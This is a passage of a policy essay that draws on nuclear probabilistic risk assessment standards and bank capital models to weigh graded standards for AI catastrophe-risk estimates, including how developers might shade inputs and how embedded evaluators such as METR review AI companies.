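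Apostolakis also asked what a proper study would cost. For a plant with only a minimal, outdated study, Fleming guessed about $1 million to analyze core melts and half a million to analyze releases. Apostolakis thought people were spending about that much arguing over when they needed a good PRA. A colleague, John Sieber, said that a million dollars still mattered in a plant's budget and that keeping a study current took at least two full-time staff.

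In October, Apostolakis asked why everyone couldn't just agree on grade 3. Fleming answered that grades let a company see which decisions its current study could support and which would have to wait until it had paid for improvements. A grade 2 study might be enough to show that a group of valves was unimportant. If every plant had to reach grade 3 first, the industry would spend millions before anyone used the results. Fleming also thought that quality came from using a PRA in actual decisions, because analysts then had to ask whether their conclusions followed from their work. He didn't think a standard or a peer review produced quality by itself.

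This is a good argument for letting developers begin with rough risk models, but a weaker one for grades, since developers could use a model in decisions and improve it without a grade.

Later in the meeting Apostolakis said, "I think defining categories right now is premature". He thought arguing about definitions was causing more trouble than the categories were worth. He wanted the NRC to collect examples of real decisions and what each had needed from a PRA, and to think about categories afterwards. William Shack, another adviser, disagreed. He thought categories were a handy way to describe how complete and detailed each part of a study was, as long as nobody used them to settle in advance what a decision required. Mary Drouin of the NRC's staff added that several utilities wanted to know the minimum. Apostolakis accepted a minimum that would apply to every PRA.

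Apostolakis objected that engineers had too little experience of using risk studies. Lack of data had little to do with it, since by 2000 American engineers had decades of equipment records and a risk study for nearly every reactor. Critics of AI standards could make the same objection more strongly, because AI developers' safety frameworks hardly use numerical risk estimates, so there are few decisions based on them to learn from. A standard issued for trial use might lead to more such decisions.

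### From three categories to two

A small group from the NRC and the industry had already begun to fix the draft. It met for two days in September 2000 and concluded that ASME should not define categories according to the decision being made, because a single decision might need different categories for different parts of a study. The group proposed defining them instead by how broad and detailed the analysis was, how much it used the plant's own data, and how realistic it was. Category II would represent current good practice, and Category I would be the minimum for an analysis to deserve the name PRA. The group also wanted ASME to remove words such as "may" and "consider", which left readers unsure whether they had to do anything.

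ASME published the standard about 18 months later, but three disputes were still open in April 2003, when the NRC was preparing to endorse it (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Proposed Resolution of Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1122*, 2003).

Analysts had to treat "dominant" accident sequences more carefully than others, but the definition of "dominant" was ambiguous. Suppose five sequences contribute 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the risk. Two of them are dominant if the threshold is 20%, and all five are if it is 5%. The NRC's staff wanted to test a numerical definition, but ASME and the industry objected. The staff also wanted peer reviewers to judge whether a study's key assumptions were valid, while the standard only required analysts to identify them. Finally, the staff wanted a minimum list of topics that every review must cover, while the standard only suggested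 topics.

The advisers sided with the staff on all three. The NRC's trial soon showed that the dispute about assumptions mattered, because none of the five plants had adequately addressed its key uncertainties. A plant could get good grades for its pumps and valves while the assumptions behind its total went largely unexamined.

The categories lasted two decades. The 2022 edition dropped Category III, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ANS Standards Committee publishes joint ASME/ANS standard for level 1/large early release* (2024). Jung, Jin and Kang (2024) explain in *A Review of ASME/ANS PRA Standard 2022 with Focus on Fire PRA* that it was dropped because Category II already calls for refined and realistic analysis of whatever contributes significantly to the risk. A standard is supposed to set minimum requirements, so it didn't need a further level. When the American Nuclear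 Society removed Category III from a companion standard in 2024, it gave the same reason and added that it was not discouraging analysts from going further.

The drafters abolished the high grade rather than the low ones Apostolakis had wanted to remove. The result is still closer to what he asked for, with one level of good practice that suffices for most decisions and a lower one that is occasionally enough. As of August 2025, however, the NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, showed no revision of the NRC's endorsement since 2020. That endorsement was of the 2009 edition, which still had all three categories.

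The 2022 edition also addressed several old complaints. An appendix now defines the verbs used in the requirements. Numerical limits govern when analysts may leave out minor contributors. One requires each omitted item to add less than 1% to the relevant total, and all omitted items together to add no more than 5%. A new section sets requirements for checking newly developed methods before analysts use them in a plant's PRA, which partly addresses the fear that standards keep methods from changing.

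The drafters of the nuclear standard also merged many detailed rules. Jung and colleagues counted 139 requirements for fire studies, down from 169. In one case, nine requirements about electrical cables became one asking for "a structured and systematic process". This gives analysts more freedom, but reviewers must use more judgment, since two of them may disagree about what counts as systematic. More than 20 years later, the drafters were still looking for the balance they had sought in 1999.

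This doesn't make the 2002 standard a failure, but it does suggest that the first AI standard would have the wrong number of grades and unclear wording, and that the committee that writes it should expect to rewrite it. Two grades might be enough. A committee that chose three because nuclear engineers did would be copying a scheme those engineers have since given up.

### What reviewers found at Braidwood

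The best case for grading made at the October meeting was Fleming's account of the Braidwood plant in Illinois. Its owner, ComEd, wanted permission to keep an emergency diesel generator out of service for up to 14 days. In September 1999, while ComEd was updating the plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a team from other companies came to review it.

Such a team had six or seven members, who together spent two to three person-months on the work. They used a checklist of 209 items, grouped under about ten elements, and graded each element but not the study as a whole. For every problem, they filled in a form that described it, ranked its urgency and recommended a remedy. The whole team had to agree on the most urgent problems.

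Braidwood's elements all received grade 3, the level intended for decisions like ComEd's, but many of these grades were conditional on specific corrections, without which they would have been grade 2. The list of events that could start an accident needed three serious problems fixed to earn a full grade 3. ComEd addressed the problems in a major update of the PRA. When largely the same reviewers graded Braidwood's sister plant, Byron, about a year later, they lifted all but one of the conditions.

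ComEd also altered the plant to reduce a risk the PRA had identified, that flooding in one building could disable important cooling pumps. Its engineers had learned by taking part in reviews elsewhere how similar plants protected the seals of their main coolant pumps, and they adopted one of the methods, backup cooling from the fire-fighting water system. The NRC asked what ComEd had done about the most serious findings and gave its permission in September 2000.

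Fleming had worked on ComEd's side, so the account isn't neutral. Most of the reviewers at Byron had earlier criticized Braidwood, so their approval shows that ComEd had satisfied them, which is weaker evidence than approval from a new team. Still, the review found specific faults, and ComEd fixed them.

It is less clear that the grades were responsible. Fleming said that ComEd had not used them directly in its case to the NRC, and that the forms describing each problem were the most valuable product of a review. Grades helped keep reviews consistent. They probably also gave ComEd a target, since "grade 3 if you fix these three things" is easier to act on than a long list of criticisms. But reviewers would have found the same faults if they had produced only the forms.

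Fleming also claimed that peer review had already made PRAs more consistent from plant to plant. He said that a few years earlier, most of the variation in results had come from assumptions, judgments and scope that had nothing to do with the plants. The problem was real. The NRC's staff had found that some results varied with the analysts' tools, and a critic at the same meeting presented figures on optimistic plant studies. But Fleming gave no data for the improvement. He attributed it to reviewers who came from similar plants and took ideas back to their own. That would make studies more alike even if the ideas were wrong. For example, if ten plants borrowed the same failure rate from one another, their results would be more similar even if that rate were five times too low.

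Graham Wallis, another adviser, asked Fleming whether improving a study's structure necessarily increased confidence in its answer. Fleming replied that reviewers looked closely at whether the results made sense. That is a check on plausibility, and people tend to find the results they expect plausible. For example, officials at the Atomic Energy Commission had found a rate of one core melt in a million years entirely plausible.

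### Nine teams and one simulator

Checking whether careful analysts are right requires comparing their estimates with what happens. Core melts are too rare for this, but operators make errors often enough. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which nine teams of analysts predicted how often control-room crews would fail at particular tasks. Four crews of licensed operators from an American plant then faced accidents involving those tasks in the plant's training simulator.

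The analysts visited the plant, watched a crew in training and interviewed the instructors. Eight teams formed four pairs, with each pair using a different established method, and the ninth team used a hybrid. Both teams in a pair had the same method and information, so differences between their analyses had to come from the analysts.

| Situation in which the crew had to act | Crews that failed | Difficulty |
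|---|---|---|
| Loss of cooling water and of water to the pump seals | 4 of 4 | Very difficult |
| Loss of feedwater, then a broken steam generator tube | 3 of 4 | Difficult |
| The same accident, another task | 0 of 4 | Fairly difficult to difficult |
| A broken steam generator tube alone | 0 of 3 | Easy |

For most tasks, teams using the same method gave probabilities within about a factor of ten of each other. One large gap arose because a team had misunderstood the task. Most methods ranked the tasks correctly, apart from some confusion over which of the top two was harder. This fits the nuclear regulators' old advice to trust rankings more than magnitudes.

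A factor of ten is a lot for a single input. If an accident requires operators to fail at two such tasks, two teams' results could differ a hundredfold.

Many teams also underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest task. Only four crews attempted it, but that is enough to reveal a large error. All four failed, which would happen only 1 time in 10,000 if the chance of failure were 10%. The simulator was much less useful for checking estimates for the easiest task. All nine teams agreed the last task was the easiest, but a couple of them gave it a far lower chance of failure than the rest. Three successes can't show who was right, because they would be unsurprising whether the chance of failure was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

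Some teams went well beyond what their method required and studied in detail how the accident would unfold. They tended to understand it better, but Liao and colleagues found that this did not necessarily make their probabilities more accurate. The methods gave little guidance on turning a more detailed description into a number, so they improvised. A grader would probably have given these teams higher marks for thoroughness, but those marks would have been a poor guide to whose probabilities to trust.

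Other results are more favorable to standards. Much of the disagreement within pairs came from choices that the methods left open, such as which steps to count when estimating how long a task takes, or whether to assume that operators would notice and correct a mistake. A standard can settle some of these choices, or at least require analysts to state them. Either would help reviewers find the source of a disagreement.

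The teams also seem to have agreed more than those in an earlier international experiment, except on the easiest task. Liao and colleagues suggest that analysts may have learned from the earlier results, which most of them knew. They may also have found American crews easier to predict, or benefited from visiting the plant. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right. But if learning was the cause, analysts benefited from seeing how earlier predictions had turned out, which they can't learn from a grade.

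The study has limits as a test of graded standards. Nobody assigned the teams to work at a higher or lower grade, and the organizers defined some tasks more strictly than an ordinary PRA would, so that they could tell clearly whether a crew had failed. The study still shows how far apart competent analysts' estimates can be when they follow the same method, and that more thorough work doesn't guarantee a better estimate.

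### Grading an AI expert's judgment

A graded review can catch some of the faults in AI risk models. For instance, a reviewer with a checklist could have sent back the ransomware estimate whose author had apparently overlooked the baseline.

Reviewers have much more trouble detecting a wrong judgment when it is careful and well documented. A standard could have required the people who forecast the laboratory trial of novices to give their reasons, state their ranges and answer independently. They might well have complied and received a high grade. Their figure for people with AI was about five times too high, but a reviewer could have learned that only from the trial's results, not from the paperwork.

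An AI standard could therefore assess the track record of expert judgments separately from their documentation. Analysts could earn a middle grade by recording who gave the estimate, what evidence they had and how the team combined the answers. For a higher grade, they would have to show that similar judgments had come close to measured results. Estimates of how novices perform in a laboratory could eventually qualify, but estimates of how many people would attempt a biological attack would stay at the middle grade regardless of how many experts endorsed them.

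Researchers could also test the grades directly, which would be hard for the nuclear industry to do with core melts. Before the next trial of how much AI helps novices or hackers, organizers could ask several teams to predict the results. Some teams would make a quick estimate at the lowest grade, and others would follow all the requirements of a higher one. Comparing teams at the same grade would show how much the estimates depend on who makes them, and the trial results would show which grade produced more accurate predictions. If the more rigorous teams did no better, a high grade would still mean that an estimate was easy to check, but it would not be a reason to trust the estimate more.

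## Would developers game the standard?

Critics fear that developers that need a low risk estimate before they can release an AI system would game a standard by choosing methods and inputs that favor a low figure while meeting every written requirement. Peer reviewers can usually assume that analysts want to hear about their mistakes, but a developer in this position may not want to.

### How small choices multiply

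Suppose a certain kind of attack has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and the regulator's risk threshold is 0.1%. The developer's risk model multiplies ten inputs, and its analyst sets each one 20% too low. The total then shrinks by a factor of

0.8¹⁰ = 0.107,

to about 11% of its proper value. The reported risk is 0.054%, so the developer may release the system.

Experts' ranges for such inputs often extend a factor of 2 in either direction, so each of the ten choices could be defended. If a reviewer corrected three of them, the total would still be only 21% of its proper value, because the seven remaining errors multiply. If the total were a sum of ten separate risks, lowering each by 20% would lower the total by only 20%.

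This can happen without anyone lying. Analysts who check a surprisingly high input twice and a surprisingly low one once will bias the estimate in the same direction, and may sincerely believe the result.

The best sign that a developer has gamed the standard is that the errors all lean the same way. If each of ten inputs were equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors were independent, all ten would be too low only about once in 1,000 times. But a reviewer who grades each input separately, as the nuclear standard requires, could pass all ten without noticing the pattern.

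### Nuclear studies and the operating record

David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, found one-sided errors of this kind in American reactor studies. He presented his evidence to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in October 2000. Plant owners had carried out the studies on their own reactors in the early 1990s, at the NRC's request. Lochbaum compared them with records the NRC had since compiled of how often safety systems actually worked.

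Every plant's study used a higher reliability for boiling water reactors' high-pressure water injection system than the operating record showed. For another cooling system, 7 of 30 plants had uncertainty ranges that did not overlap the range from the record, and no plant's range reached as high as the record's average failure rate. If both sets had been accurate 90% ranges of similar width, only about 1 pair in 50 should have failed to overlap. Plants had also been getting more reliable, so studies based on older data should, if anything, have looked too pessimistic.

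For turbine-driven pumps, some plants' estimated failure rates were above the record and others below it, as one would expect from honest estimates, so the bias did not seem to come from the data on individual parts. Lochbaum suspected that it arose when analysts decided which pump failures counted as failures of the whole system, though he couldn't prove it. A difference in definitions could make nearly every plant err in the same direction without anyone intending it, so one-sided errors are only weak evidence of motive, even though they are good evidence of bias.

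The committee's chairman, Dana Powers, pointed out that the NRC had asked owners to look for weak points, not to produce rigorous risk figures, and that many of the studies were first attempts. George Apostolakis added that other NRC reports had found that some studies overestimated how often accidents begin, so the evidence was mixed. Richard Barrett of the NRC's staff doubted one of the charts, which showed a safety system failing 30% to 70% of the time, because he remembered figures of a few percent.

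Powers also said that "it doesn't take a genius" to make a total support one position or another, but that regulators seldom used totals. They placed a plant's total on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 2 or 3 hardly mattered, and then looked mainly at how much a proposed change would raise or lower the risk.

This is only partly reassuring, because ten shaded inputs can move a total by a factor of nine, nearly a power of ten. An owner can also distort the estimated effect of a change. Lochbaum worried that an owner who wanted to make a risky change would adjust other inputs at the same time so that the net effect looked neutral. A regulator can prevent this by requiring the owner to keep every other input fixed.

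Apostolakis asked whether the NRC had ever made a bad decision because of an optimistic study. Lochbaum had no example and had not looked for one, since he wanted to prevent future mistakes. But he thought officials sometimes relied too heavily on risk estimates. NRC staff had dismissed a steam generator inspection at the Indian Point 2 reactor as unimportant, and in his view they had given 99% of the weight to one of the five factors they were supposed to consider.

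Lochbaum thought risk studies had made plants safer, and he wanted to keep them. But he wanted the NRC to set standards for them before relying on them any further, and he agreed that the requirements should rise with the decision at stake. Both sides of the AI debate can therefore cite him. Critics can say that analysts with a lot of discretion produced optimistic figures across a whole industry. Supporters can reply that this happened before there was a standard, and that Lochbaum, who exposed the problem, asked for one. He also gave supporters a reason to be careful with grades when he said that, under an earlier NRC scheme for rating plants, owners whom the agency liked tended to get the good marks.

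Lochbaum (2017) returned to the subject in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, 15 years after the standard came out. He compared the NRC's and the industry's risk estimates for ten violations that the NRC had rated as serious since 2000. The industry's estimates averaged 12.7% of the NRC's, up from 11.8% for the ten most serious events of 1969 to 1979. He concluded that the gap had barely narrowed.

However, the older average includes Three Mile Island, which both sides put at 100% because the core had melted. The industry's figures for the other nine events averaged 2% of the NRC's. The gap therefore shrank from about fiftyfold to eightfold, a much bigger improvement than Lochbaum reported.

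Even an eightfold gap is large, but the way he chose the cases explains some of it. If two honest analysts make random errors and someone selects the cases that one of them rated most serious, the other will seem to underestimate. No one knows which side was closer to the truth. But owners had a clear reason to argue for low estimates, because the NRC used them to decide how severe a violation was, and the standard had not made the two sides agree.

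### Banks that estimated their own risk

Banking provides stronger evidence, because researchers could compare banks' estimates with what happened. Under international rules known as Basel II, which German banks began to apply in 2007, a bank could use its own models, once supervisors had approved them, to estimate how likely its borrowers were to default. A lower estimate let the bank hold less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

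*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) studied German banks' loans to companies. Banks switched to their own models gradually, so some loans came under the models while others stayed under the older, simpler rules. The models' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. With an error of that size, a loan with a reported 1% risk of default would have a true risk of 1.5% to 2%. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than loans under the older rules, yet required less capital.

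The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. Behn and his coauthors reported in the version published in 2022 that the banks with the most to gain underreported the most. Lochbaum had no comparable evidence of motive. The German result counts more against a graded standard than anything from nuclear power, because the banks' models had already passed an official review.

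Researchers could detect the shading because companies default on loans fairly often, but a shaded estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe could go unnoticed for decades.

The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes these rules, later stopped allowing internal models for operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud, computer failures and lawsuits. Banks had to estimate the annual loss they would exceed in only one year out of 1,000, and they had far too few years of data to check the estimate. In *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), the committee proposed withdrawing the models because they were complex and because banks' methods varied too much for the results to be compared. When it published the final rules in 2017, it added that some banks' capital had not covered their losses in the financial crisis, and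 that losses from misconduct and poor controls were hard to model.

A formula based on a bank's size and past losses replaced the models. For many loans, the committee let banks keep their own models but required a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it needs, to be at least 72.5% of what the standard formulas give.

Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe is more like estimating operational risk than estimating losses on ordinary loans, so the precedent is a reason not to let a developer's own total decide whether a model is released. AI regulators have no record of past losses from which to build a replacement formula, but they could copy the floor. For instance, a standard could bar developers from assuming that their filters stop more than 95% of attackers, however good their test results are.

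### Where AI developers have room to choose

Koessler and colleagues list the incentive to produce "artificially low risk estimates" as one of the main arguments against risk thresholds. No regulator yet makes the release of an AI system depend on a risk estimate, so there is little direct evidence of gaming. But there is evidence of how much room a developer would have to game one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main calculation gave 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell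 to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. A company that wanted a low figure could have defended 1.4 or even 1.1, both below the 95% interval. METR disclosed the alternatives, but a company that published only its preferred analysis would not have broken any rule.

Anthropic's own account of the same question shows how much wording can matter. Its public report in August described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In Anthropic's favor, the private version also said its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public statement accurately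 reflected the central estimate but left out most of the uncertainty.

Developers can also choose which tests to report. Suppose a filter fails against 5% of attackers, and a developer runs five trials with 60 testers each. There is about a 65% chance that in at least one trial no more than one tester gets through, a failure rate of 1.7% or less. If the developer publishes only that trial, its report will be misleading even though every figure in it is true. A standard could prevent this by requiring developers to register each trial before it begins and publish all the results.

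Developers could also game a threshold that applies to each AI model separately. Kasirzadeh warns that several models may each stay below a threshold that they exceed together. If the limit is 0.1% a year, ten models that each carry an independent risk of 0.09% all pass, though their combined risk is about 0.9%.

### Making a low estimate harder to reach

One defense is a sensitivity test, in which analysts change the inputs and recalculate the total. They often change one input at a time, which would miss the shading in the earlier example. Correcting any one of the ten inputs in that example raises the total only from 0.054% to 0.067%, still below the 0.1% threshold, while correcting all ten raises it more than ninefold. A standard should therefore require analysts to set every input that rests on judgment to the unfavorable end of its range at the same time.

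Honest developers would often fail that test too. If a calculation multiplies ten inputs, and each could be as high as twice its best estimate, the worst case is 1,024 times the overall best estimate. Regulators should treat the result as a measure of how much the total depends on the analyst's choices, not as an estimate of the risk.

A public body could also publish some of the inputs for every developer to use. The number of criminal gangs and the damage from a typical attack, for example, don't depend on who built a particular filter. If the public body set six of the ten inputs, a developer who understated each of the other four by 20% would still report 41% of the proper total, compared with 11% if it understated all ten. The public body might get its figures wrong, but its mistakes would not favor one company over another.

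Apostolakis thought Lochbaum's charts were an excellent argument for making analysts use data from the plant itself. AI developers could likewise use trials of their own filters, and logs of when those filters were running, instead of figures from similar products. But the developer collects these data and decides what counts as a failure, and Lochbaum suspected that this was the source of the bias in the nuclear case. If a filter blocks most of a dangerous answer but lets one useful step through, a developer might well record a success, so the standard would have to define failure before the trials began.

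Comparing similar systems helps too. Barrett told the committee that the Wolf Creek and Callaway plants had nearly the same design, but their studies gave different totals and differed on which accidents were most important. After the owners compared their assumptions and plant designs, the results came to agree. Barrett accepted that people working together could converge on a wrong answer, but he believed these comparisons led to more correct ones. Two AI developers with similar systems could do the same, and competitors would have good reason to challenge each other's flattering assumptions.

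### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside reviewer can look for one-sided errors only by seeing the inputs. Until recently, AI companies controlled what reviewers saw and whether they could publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under such terms. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But when a company has a veto, the public can't tell whether it blocked other reviews.

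Two companies have since let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The terms vary, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explain. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's conditions.

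| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Limited to agreed subjects, for four months |
| **What the company can keep out of a report** | Information in narrow categories, but it can't veto the report | Non-public information, and any result about models used only inside the company | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
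| **What the evaluator can disclose about the limits** | Whether redactions affected its findings | Which requests for access OpenAI refused | Whether OpenAI declined to confirm what its employees said |

METR's assessment of November 2026 was an early test of the new terms. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, and it published its disagreement with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. Anthropic therefore did not use its redactions to hide METR's conclusions, but readers have to trust METR's account of the evidence.

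A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

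Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which could resolve disputes like this one. A regulator or parliamentary committee would see all the inputs in confidence, and the public would see the conclusions and a summary. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce is similar in that it sends the unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI describes that committee as independent, but it belongs to the foundation, not to a government.

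Some critics doubt these evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR disclosed the ties itself and took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it did accept free use of Anthropic's models. The point about authority is harder to answer, because an embedded evaluator can publish a criticism but can't make the company act on it. METR's team for that assessment was also small, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks.

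Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture is a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in the industry's growth. A graded standard could address some of these problems by reserving its highest grade for estimates checked by reviewers with access to every input. The developer would not be allowed to choose or pay those reviewers, who could publish a list of everything it refused to show them.

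### Whether words are harder to game

A developer that describes its risk only as "very low" does not need to skew ten inputs. METR could challenge Anthropic's description of its research speed because Anthropic had mentioned a factor of 2. If Anthropic had written only "significantly faster", METR would have had no figure to compare with 1.97.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. A trial can falsify the claim that a filter stops 95% of attackers much more easily than the claim that the filter is "robust".

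Companies can also bend rules that contain no probabilities. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects a company to change its threshold, or find a way to ignore it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, so their judgment may sometimes be better than their rules. Either way, an outsider can't predict what a company will do from what it has published.

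Unquantified claims are therefore easier to game than numbers, but a gamed number with a high grade can do more harm because officials are more likely to trust it. German banks' estimates determined how much capital they had to hold, so a lower estimate saved them money. An AI developer similarly gains a great deal from getting its total risk estimate below a threshold that decides a release, but little from fooling itself about which of two filters works better. If developers had to publish graded estimates for a few years before any release depended on them, reviewers could learn how each company chooses its inputs while it had little reason to bias them. Reviewers could then easily see if a company's estimates dropped suddenly once releases depended on them.
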